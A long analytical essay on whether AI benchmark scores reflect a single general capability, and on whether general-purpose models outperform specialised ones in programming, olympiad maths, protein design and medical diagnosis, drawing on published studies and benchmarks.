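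Krakauer also reports that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative once G is removed, and interprets this as a sign of trade-offs between skills. But removing a component with nearly equal weights on five tests forces the average remaining correlation to about −0.25, whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The pattern among these correlations is more informative, because competition maths stays positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school maths with programming, which suggests two smaller groups of skills.

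Krakauer considers G's change in direction most significant. Adding DeepSeek V3 to the data shifted the weights of the five benchmarks in G by 6.4 degrees, more than adding any other model did. That is still a small change, since the old and new weights have a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical.

### How much one number loses

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a larger and newer sample of 96 versions of leading models that had all been tested on the same twelve benchmarks by July 2026. (A model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two versions.) Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79. Parallel analysis kept one factor. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the first accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation the benchmarks share.

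Zhu also directly measured how much information is lost by using a single number. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. Zhu hid each of these in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores, and three separate factors explained 81 per cent, so using one number lost some information, but not much. The test was fairly easy, though, because the eleven always included the other three of these four benchmarks. All twelve were also text-only, because Zhu had left out the one benchmark with images, which too few models had taken.

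Other studies find a similar factor but differ on what underlies it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors in 60 models, but used a looser rule for deciding how many to keep.

The result also depends on whether researchers analyse whole benchmarks or individual tasks. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed individual tasks within two programming benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 50.5 per cent of the variation in one but only 16.5 per cent in the other. Averaging hundreds of tasks removes most of the noise in single-task results, but it can also hide real differences. In the second benchmark, for example, the next component separated models built for code from general-purpose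 ones.

### What else could produce the correlation

In a school with pupils aged 6 to 16, reading speed and long-jump distance rise together because both rise with age. Model size could make language models' scores on different tasks rise together in the same way. Kearns found that the first factor accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variation in 19 reasoning tasks, and thinks it mostly reflects size. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

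Kearns then fitted a model in which size influences the abilities and scores level off near the top and bottom of each test. The dominant factor split into two, with 41 and 36 per cent. But a version that ignored size and levelled off scores in the same way produced almost the same split, with 41 and 37 per cent. Levelling off the scores therefore seems to account for most of the split.

Release date is another possible explanation for the first factor. In Zhu's data, controlling for it lowered the factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, although with so few models the true drop could be anywhere from zero to 33 percentage points. Zhu warns that such corrections can remove too much, because later models really are better. If size or better training raises one general ability, controlling for size or date also removes some of the variation in that ability.

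Shared training data is harder to rule out. Krakauer notes that all these models learned from overlapping collections of internet text, so they may have picked up the same separate skills in similar proportions. None of these studies can correct for this overlap, because companies rarely disclose their training text.

The correlation could also come from developers' decisions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability.

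In Epoch AI's data, the first component explained about half of the variation. Models scored high on a second component, which was only borderline significant, if they were good at operating computers but poor at vision and advanced maths. The highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefit apparently did not carry over fully to mathematics. This fits the contingent world a little better.

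The choice of tests also affects the result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* finds a strong general factor but treats it partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, because many of them seem to measure the same thing. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that has not leaked into training data and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know which tests are unusual for a model, because they don't know what is in its training data.

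### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think no statistical method will produce a true scale of intelligence. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments, but see no neutral way to weigh the many kinds of goals and environments against one another. Vision is one of their examples. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it is unclear why it should count toward the same quantity as solving word puzzles. Leaving vision out, however, would exclude a large part of what human minds do.

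Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish familiar intelligence from strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. AI is the strangest so far, because its structure and history differ from those of any animal. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within a single subject.

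Whether performance across many tasks reflects one ability affects what a test result can show. Critics of image-recognition programs point out that changes to a picture too small for people to see can make a program misidentify it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. In their view, a bizarre error reveals little more than a blind spot. They are also cautious about success, since a high IQ score may indicate wider abilities in a person, where high scores and wider abilities tend to go together, but may not in a machine.

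Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated. Defenders of such a scale have a good answer, because the measured correlations between abilities are strong among current language models. If every pair of Zhu's twelve benchmarks had the average correlation of 0.79, the average of any six would have a correlation of about 0.96 with the average of the other six. So although the weights may be arbitrary, most choices of weights would rank the models in nearly the same order.

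That answer applies only to comparisons between language models, on the kinds of tests people have given them. It does not justify placing a model and a person on the same scale, as people do when they ask whether AI has reached human level. Models and people would have to share a similar pattern of strengths and weaknesses for that.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising. The questions consist of 136 originals, each with three close variants. The group at Google kept an original only if at least three of four people answered it correctly without tools, which usually took them about a minute.

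Every model answered each question six times. The main measure estimates the chance that a model would get a whole family right on four tries at each question, or 16 tries in all:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

where c is the number of correct answers out of six to question j. Suppose a model makes a single mistake in its 24 answers to a family. Its average accuracy is 96 per cent, but the formula gives (5/15) × 1 × 1 × 1, or 33 per cent.

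The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when all 16 tries had to succeed. Five of the 18 models show how much the choice of measure matters (figures in per cent):

| Model | At least one of 16 right | Single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100 | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 100 | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
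| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 91.2 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.5 | 74.8 | 25.6 |

The five models are almost equal in their best performance. Their single-try averages differ more, but Opus 5.5 still looks close to Astra on this measure, although it is nearly five times as likely to make an error somewhere in a family. The averages also don't show how errors are distributed. If Astra's errors were scattered at random, it would get all 16 right only 70 per cent of the time. It does much better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time, and it rarely misses the others.

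About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, mainly misjudging positions or directions and miscounting objects. More reasoning helped little with these. When the group reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score for all 16 tries fell by 42 points on maths and procedural questions but by only 3 on vision. The 73 per cent is partly due to the test's design, since 58 per cent of the questions include a picture, but other studies also find that vision is a weak point. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53 per cent of 8,573 failures on visual puzzles to perception and only 5 per cent to abstract reasoning.

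People and models also did badly on different kinds of question. Across 19 kinds, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predicted this kind of profile. Some of the contrast comes from how Kelly and colleagues selected the questions, since they kept only those that at least one model in a panel had failed. The result identifies models' blind spots but doesn't measure how often they affect ordinary work.

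Within vision, too, models are weak at some tasks but not others. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly judged whether objects were near one another 86 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for people. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra scored highest in 11 and tied for highest in 3, but two other models led in the rest.

The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. On the original questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, a single person was right 91 per cent of the time, below the top models' average. If a person had that accuracy on every question and their errors were independent, they would get all four questions in a family right 68 per cent of the time. Nobody gave people the variants or asked them to repeat the questions, so we don't know how they would score over 16 tries.

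Which measure to use depends on what happens to a wrong answer. A mathematician with a proof checker can let a model try 16 times and keep the one proof that passes, so the model's best performance matters most. A company that lets a model read thousands of delivery notes without supervision needs the figures in the last column of the table. The Epoch Capabilities Index is built from best results, so it suits the mathematician better than the company. Averaging over more benchmarks would not fix this, because a high average on each benchmark can still hide how often a model makes careless errors.

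## Whether general-purpose models outperform specialised ones

A company that designs proteins wants the best system for that job. It may not care how the system does on law exams, or whether one ability lies behind both tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues think the best system will usually be a specialist, and they give two theoretical reasons, which they treat as one. The better known is a theorem from the 1990s.

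### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem is about programs that learn from labelled examples to label new ones. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible task of this kind. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that, for yes-or-no labels, every method averages exactly 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples.

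Take a spam filter that has studied thousands of emails and must now label two new ones, A and B. There are four possible labellings, and all four are compatible with the old emails. Here is the accuracy of two rules, in per cent:

| Correct labels | Rule 1: "both are spam" | Rule 2: "only A is spam" |
|---|---|---|
| A spam, B spam | 100 | 50 |
| A spam, B genuine | 50 | 100 |
| A genuine, B spam | 50 | 0 |
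| A genuine, B genuine | 0 | 50 |
| **Average** | **50** | **50** |

The other two rules, "neither is spam" and "only B is spam", also average 50. Adding more emails would not change this, because each new one is spam in exactly half of the possible labellings.

The average gives the four labellings equal weight, but in practice they aren't equally likely. If every earlier email from the same sender was spam, the first labelling might have a probability of 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each. Rule 1 would then average 80 per cent, while Rule 2 would stay at 50 per cent.

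Goldblum and colleagues base their reply on this point. The chance that random labels for 1,000 examples have a description even 20 bits shorter than the full list is less than one in 500,000. Labels in real datasets have much shorter descriptions because they follow patterns. Neural networks also tend to learn simple patterns, even on data they weren't designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged the columns as pixels and fed them to a network built for photographs. The network learned enough from these meaningless pictures for the researchers to prove that it would beat chance on new data.

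They also dispute that a person has to choose the right method for each problem, since a program can try many and keep the best. One bound they use is

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

R is a method's true error rate, and R̂ is its error rate on n test examples. P is the weight given to the method before the test, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 10,000 examples and δ at 5 per cent, the true error of a single method is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. For the best-scoring of 1,000 equally weighted methods, the margin is 2.2 points. A general system could therefore contain 1,000 specialised methods and choose among them, with a margin about one point wider than for a single method.

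The theorem gives little support to specialists, because their performance averaged over all possible tasks is also no better than chance. Under a second version, every learning method fails at some task where another succeeds, but that task may be one nobody would ever set. The reply is also limited because it defends a single learning method, which can still train a separate model for each task, as AlphaZero's did for chess, Go and shogi.

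### Spreading a budget over more tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system spending a finite amount of energy on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because each task would then get almost nothing. They compare this to ecology, where an organism that can live in many environments rarely has the ideal traits for any of them.

This is a separate argument. The no-free-lunch theorem would hold for a learner with unlimited computing power, and the energy argument would hold even if all tasks had the same structure. It is also the more persuasive of the two, though nobody is trying to build a system for infinitely many tasks. With a finite number, the outcome depends on how much of the training for one task helps with the others. In a very simple model, the amount of training that benefits each task is

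$$b = B\left(s + \frac{1-s}{K}\right)$$

where B is the total budget, K is the number of tasks and s is the share of training that helps with all of them. For ten tasks and a budget of 100, b is 10 if nothing carries over, 55 if half does and 91 if nine-tenths does. A specialist with the same budget gets the full 100, so it stays ahead unless everything carries over.

But the budgets are rarely the same. A developer who can sell one model to users of all ten tasks may be able to spend 1,000 on it. If half of the training carries over between tasks, each task benefits from 550, compared with 100 for a specialist. So Goldfeder and colleagues are right about equal budgets, but a general-purpose model can outperform specialists if its larger market funds a larger budget.

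### What happens when one model learns more domains

Training on one domain sometimes harms performance on another, contrary to the simple model's assumption. This is called "negative transfer", a term for which Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 2017 review. It can happen when tasks compete for a model's capacity or push its parameters in opposite directions. For example, "chat" means a conversation in English and a cat in French, and a very small model may not have the capacity to learn both meanings.

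Researchers have compared general and specialised models most thoroughly in languages. Tyler Chang and colleagues, in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), trained over 10,000 small models on more than 250 languages. Adding some text in other languages improved performance in languages with little text of their own, at best about as much as increasing their own text by 33 per cent. Performance got worse in languages with plenty of text. The largest models had only 45 million parameters, however, so they ran out of capacity early.

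*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) studied 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. It estimates that covering twice as many languages without losing quality takes a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so it almost doubles, much as it would if the developer trained a second model for the new languages instead. The combined model needs 17 per cent less text in each language, but each answer takes about 18 per cent more computation. For languages, then, breadth has no large overall effect on the resources needed, and it helps mainly where text is scarce.

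Very different kinds of data can compete more strongly at first. Aghajanyan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), ran over 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images and code. They described the effect of combining two kinds as

$$\Delta = -C + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Δ is the change in loss compared with the average of two models that each learn one kind of data. C is the most that the two kinds can help each other. The other terms are the harm from competition between them, which shrinks as the number of parameters N and the amount of data D grow. With invented numbers, if C is 0.10 and the harm is 0.20 at a billion parameters, 0.10 at 10 billion and 0.05 at 100 billion, combining the data raises the loss in the smallest model, leaves it unchanged in the middle one and lowers it in the largest.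 In a test of the formula, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text clearly beat the models that had learned only one of the two.

Experiments on small models can exaggerate how much breadth harms performance. The same formula also allows for pairs of domains where C is close to zero, and for those pairs a larger model would only reduce the harm.

Goldfeder and colleagues also answer that many large models specialise internally, because they send each token through only some of their parameters. Mixtral's developers call the parts of their model experts, but when they looked for experts that handled particular topics, such as biology, they found no obvious pattern. The parts were specialised only in some other sense. The answer also makes Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction about protein specialists hard to test, because if a general system wins, they can say that it must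 have specialised internally.

### Specialising a general model after training

Developers can also start with a general model and specialise it, so that the specialised model doesn't have to learn grammar and common knowledge from scratch. Most specialised language models are now made this way. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4b micro, which designs proteins, began as a scaled-down GPT-4o, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in the forum thread *Accelerating life sciences research*.

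The results have been mixed. Jeong and colleagues, in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), compared open medical models with the general models they were built from, adjusting the prompts for each model separately because a prompt that suits the medical version can put the original at a disadvantage. Given three worked examples, the medical language models were better than their originals in 12.1 per cent of comparisons, tied in 49.8 per cent and were worse in 38.2 per cent. The medical model built from a knowledge graph similarly gained only about a third of a point on outside exams.

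Most of the specialised models in Jeong's study were made just by training general-purpose models on more medical text. The general-purpose models had probably already been trained on much of that text, and further training can damage other skills, such as following instructions. Specialising has worked much better in programming, where a model can be trained by scoring its attempts at problems.

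### Programming contests

OpenAI made one of the few direct comparisons between a specialist model and a later generalist from the same family. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI specialised o1, its first reasoning model, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. To make the specialised version, o1-ioi, OpenAI gave o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, and engineers wrote a strategy for choosing among its answers.

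IOI problems consist of subtasks that earn separate points, so o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It also wrote test inputs, ran all the programs on them and grouped programs that gave identical outputs. A scoring formula with weights tuned on earlier contests ranked the groups. The system then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The later model, o3, had further reinforcement learning but no strategy written by people. OpenAI compared the systems on past contests from CodeForces, a programming site where players have ratings similar to those in chess:

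| System | Rating | Percentile of human players |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reasoning training | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, without the strategy | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, but extra training on code contributed only 134 of these. The simplest part of the strategy, rejecting programs that fail the tests supplied with the problem, contributed 285. Without any of this specialisation, o3's rating was 510 points higher than the specialised o1's.

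At the IOI itself, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, around the middle of the human field and below the roughly 360 needed for gold. Submitting 50 of its programs per problem at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, it would have scored 362, so it had often written better programs than the ones submitted. On the same problems, o3 scored 396 with 50 submissions per problem. It wrote about 1,000 programs for each, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which it had reasoned longest.

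During training, o3 developed its own way to check its programs. For a hard problem, it often writes a second program that is slow but obviously correct, runs both on small inputs and compares the outputs. This method partly replaces the engineers' strategy, and o3 can also use it on problems for which nobody has written a strategy.

This is good evidence that general training can replace a particular hand-built strategy. It is weaker evidence that general models outperform specialised ones, because o3 used much more training compute than o1, and the version tested on the IOI problems was also trained on newer data. OpenAI did not report how o3 would have scored with the o1-ioi strategy added. o3's training also included a lot of programming, so it is general mainly in comparison with o1-ioi.

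Later work suggests that specialisation still helps. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) took OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, and added a strategy much like o1-ioi's. The strategy generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from each in turn. It brought an open model to the gold-medal standard at the IOI for the first time, on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) specialises the training too, with selected problems, synthetic examples of reasoning and rewards for programs that run correctly. It used the 2025 contest to choose between pipeline designs, so the 2026 contest is the fairer test.

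In programming, a new general-purpose model can outperform a specialised model from the previous generation, and specialising the new model can improve it further. Whether a specialist or a generalist does better therefore depends partly on which came out later.

### Olympiad mathematics

Mathematics went through a similar change between 2024 and 2025, although the specialised and general-purpose models were tested on different problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind used two specialised systems. AlphaProof worked in the proof language Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. After people translated the problems into formal language, the systems solved four of the six and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. The geometry problem took 19 seconds, but others took up to three days. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

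At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an advanced version of Gemini, Google's general model, solved five of six problems and scored 35, the minimum for a gold medal. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the contest's time limit. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35.

The general systems were clearly faster and needed less help from people. Their higher scores are weaker evidence, because they come from different contests and all models improved in the year between them. Aristotle, a specialised system from the company Harmonic that proves theorems in Lean, also solved five of the 2025 problems, so specialised systems were still competitive. Google had also given its Gemini model extra training on proofs, along with a collection of good solutions and some general hints about olympiad problems.

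A computer can check Aristotle's Lean proofs in full, while people had to read and grade Gemini's English ones. The scores don't reflect this practical advantage, which matters more in research than in an olympiad because research problems have no official solution and their proofs may run to hundreds of pages.

### Proteins and cells

The best-known success of a specialised model is AlphaFold, in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence. In a blind international test in 2020, its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on known protein structures, and it takes as input a protein's sequence and related sequences from other species. If two positions in those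 sequences tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein.

General models now compete with specialists on the reverse problem, designing a protein for a given purpose. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented designs that its models had made by reasoning and writing ordinary code. Asked for a small protein that would attach to a receptor called IL-7Rα, for example, the model first proposed two ways in which the proteins might fit together. It then wrote and ran a program to explore suitable shapes, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) describes. OpenAI tested the models on 14 kinds of task. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) gives these scores, all calculated by computer, against specialised models:

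| Task | OpenAI's models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed piece | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The 43.7 per cent figure comes from an internal research model that OpenAI has not released. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion at designing shapes. The small-molecule figure does come from GPT-6.2, but OpenAI acknowledges that memory may have influenced some of the benchmarks, as the model may have recalled where a molecule attaches from text it was trained on. OpenAI also reports that the models are weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence. This is the task AlphaFold performs, and Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction about protein folding has held up there so far.

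Laboratory results are stronger evidence than calculated ones. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets, and the company Onava made and tested 322 of them. Of these, 35 (10.9 per cent) attached, compared with 19 per cent in the original RFdiffusion paper. Eighteen of the 35 were for a single target. Three of the targets, IL-7Rα, PD-L1 and TrkA, were also in the RFdiffusion paper, and only nine of GPT-6.2's designs for those three worked. If Onava tested about the same number for each target, that is a success rate of under 5 per cent. The experiments differed, so the comparison is rough, but it favours the specialised model, RFdiffusion.

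GPT-6.2 designed the shapes in that experiment, but specialised models worked out the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. In a second experiment, the general-purpose models wrote sequences themselves, for parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new sequences for the loops that six small antibodies use to grip their target, 70 per cent attached. This was an easier problem because the original antibodies already worked.

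General pretraining can fail within biology too. Single-cell foundation models learn from the gene activity of millions of cells, and their developers hoped they would predict how a cell responds to a change in its genes. In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested five of them, along with two other deep-learning models, on data from an experiment that had raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 genes in pairs. The models trained on all the single-gene changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other pairs.

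The simplest baseline added up the effects of the single genes. If one gene raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units and another raises it by 3, the prediction for both together is 5. None of the deep-learning models predicted better than this baseline. Addition can't predict which pairs of genes will strengthen or cancel each other's effects. Biologists most want to find these pairs, but the deep-learning models were poor at finding them too.

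The failure of these foundation models shows why both general-purpose and specialised models should be compared with a simple baseline. In a comparison of only the seven deep-learning models, one would have come first despite being worse than addition. The result does not show that specialised models outperform models like GPT-6, because these foundation models are general only within cell biology.

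### Medical diagnosis

In October 2026 Microsoft published a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a medical system it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system was tested on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before it gives a diagnosis.

MAI-DxO is a general language model that plays five doctors. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes the roles. One keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, one chooses up to three tests per round, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost, and one checks the reasoning for contradictions. In one case, a patient kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems and never found the cause. MAI-DxO took into account the patient's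 stomach surgery and low fruit intake, tested for vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was right in 83 per cent of complex cases. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, doctors got 22 per cent without reference works and 36 per cent with them. On emergency cases the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47. The doctors were general practitioners and internists, though hospitals usually send such difficult cases to specialists or to a team. The result therefore can't show how either the general model or the human generalists would do against a specialist. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation does not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a study in a Boston hospital.

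In *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (2026), the physician Yusuf Yesil says he thinks the underlying models still account for most of the system's performance. Figures from Microsoft's 2025 preprint support this. OpenAI's o3 alone diagnosed 78.6 per cent of the cases correctly and ordered tests worth an estimated $7,850 per patient. Adding the panel of five roles raised accuracy by about one point, to 79.9 per cent, and cut the estimated cost of tests by 69 per cent, to $2,396. A version of the panel that spent nearly as much as o3 alone reached 85.5 per cent.

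The specialised part of MAI-DxO mainly stopped a capable general model from ordering unnecessary tests, which is valuable to a hospital. This part required no medical training of the model, and Microsoft can replace the model with a newer one.

### What seems to decide the result

Whether general or specialised models do better depends most clearly on the type of data. General models have done best where the problem and the answer are text or code, which are abundant in their training data. AlphaFold works with related sequences and the positions of atoms, which rarely appear in ordinary text. This division can change as general models find ways to handle other kinds of data. OpenAI's models turned questions about shape into programs, and らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that they draw on mathematics, physics and chemistry. *AMix-2* (2026) instead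 trains one model on proteins and text together, in a shared vocabulary, to replace separate models for each protein task.

Specialised models can benefit from scaling as general models do, if they have enough data from their own domain. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that larger versions of GPT-4b micro, trained on more data, improved predictably in perplexity and on protein benchmarks. OpenAI adds that such benchmarks are often of limited value, because nobody knows whether a better score means a more useful protein.

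Automatic checking helped in two ways. In training, o3 could learn from millions of attempts because a program scored each one. In use, o1-ioi gained more from rejecting programs that failed the public tests than from all its extra training on code. Diagnosis has no such automatic test, and medical models whose extra training was mostly on more text gained little. Easy checking helps any system that can practise and discard its failures, including AlphaProof and Aristotle, so it doesn't favour generalists as such.

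Reasoning time also seems to matter more than model size on some scientific questions. *LiveProteinBench* (2025) tested language models on recent protein questions and found that performance followed computation per answer more closely than parameter count. That favours general reasoning models, but the extra computation makes them expensive to use in bulk.

A specialised model can be worth building for its lower running cost alone. If it costs $2 million to build and saves ten cents per use, it pays for itself after 20 million uses. A laboratory that screens a billion molecules will pass that point quickly, but a clinic with a few hundred unusual patients never will. Falling prices for general models make the investment riskier. If a general model costs 11 cents per use and the specialised one costs one cent, a 13-fold price drop in a year, the average rate that Epoch AI found, would bring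 the general model down to about 0.8 cents. The specialised model would then need a price cut or better quality to stay competitive.

### General models that use specialised ones

In several of the best results, a general model used specialised models as tools. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that two of the company's general models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 targets. Between 22 and 35 per cent of individual designs worked, depending on the setup, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent that Anthropic considers typical today. According to the site Pondero, Claude did this by running specialised design tools.

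Human designers also use such tools, so the comparison is mostly between two ways of operating them. Claude seems to have operated them well, though the success rate depends heavily on the target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that none of 90 designs worked on maltose-binding protein, which has an unusually smooth surface. If each design had a 22 per cent chance of working, 90 failures in a row would be practically impossible. The weaker model, Opus 4.8, succeeded on TNFα, a target of anti-inflammatory drugs, where Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

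Both sides can cite this arrangement as evidence. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest specialists and combining them into systems "whose coordination is engineered rather than assumed". Claude's results support building strong specialists, since a general model gets more out of good specialists than bad ones. But they count against the advice to engineer the coordination, because here a general model did much of the coordinating itself. The small general orchestrator proposed for a society of specialist models would do the same job with much less knowledge of the field.

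The division of labour also changes what a specialised model has to be good at. The general model can understand a request in English, read a paper about the target and explain the choices, so RFdiffusion only has to produce better shapes, faster or more cheaply, than the general model could by writing its own code. OpenAI's internal model already outperforms RFdiffusion on one benchmark, but a general model would still do better to call AlphaFold to predict a protein's structure from its sequence.

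## Whether broad training produces new ideas and fast learning

Many critics accept that scaling lets a model attempt more tasks but deny that it adds depth or adaptability. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, calls what scaling produces "broader narrow intelligence". Kriuk grants that scale has been "triumphant" at coverage, but argues that it has helped only partly with adapting to new tasks, because people still choose the prompts, examples and settings for further training. Kriuk also argues that scale has done almost nothing to let a system change its own structure. For example, a language model with 70 billion parameters stays a language model even when a decision tree would suit the problem better.

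The point about structure matters less than it seems, because a language model can write a program that builds a decision tree, run it and use the answer. The other doubts need evidence, and ordinary benchmarks provide little, since a model may have read the answers or something close to them during training. Tasks that nobody had solved when the model was trained are a better test.

### An algorithm for 3-SAT

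The 3-SAT problem is to find out whether any choice of values makes every bracket true in a formula such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)", where each bracket contains at most three yes-or-no variables. Trying every choice for 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ steps. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a web page last checked on 10 August 2026, lists the problem as open. The best method then known took about 1.307ⁿ steps for n variables, which is 400 billion steps for 100 variables and 2 × 10²³ for 200. The challenge was to reduce the 1.307 to below 1.3069.

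Many computer scientists assumed that nobody could do much better. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the time needed in the worst case is exponential in the number of variables (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this hypothesis in October. Here o(n) means an exponent that grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were √n, for example, 100 variables would take about 1,000 steps and 200 would take about 18,000. The real exponent is different, and the new algorithm could still be slower than the old ones on formulas of practical size. The new algorithm also counts how many choices of values satisfy the formula, which is a harder problem.

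An internal research version of Claude found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. It wrote 14 million tokens in the process, about as much text as a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the proof has been checked using the proof assistant Lean. A model at OpenAI independently proved a similar result at about the same time.

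### An operator with no invariant subspace

When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. The axis is therefore an invariant subspace of the rotation, meaning a line, plane or larger flat space that the transformation maps into itself. With complex numbers and finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation has an invariant line. The invariant subspace problem asks what happens in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, where each point is an endless list of numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. Does every linear operator that stretches distances by at most some fixed factor leave a closed subspace invariant, apart from zero and the whole space? (A closed subspace contains the limit of any sequence of its points that converges.)

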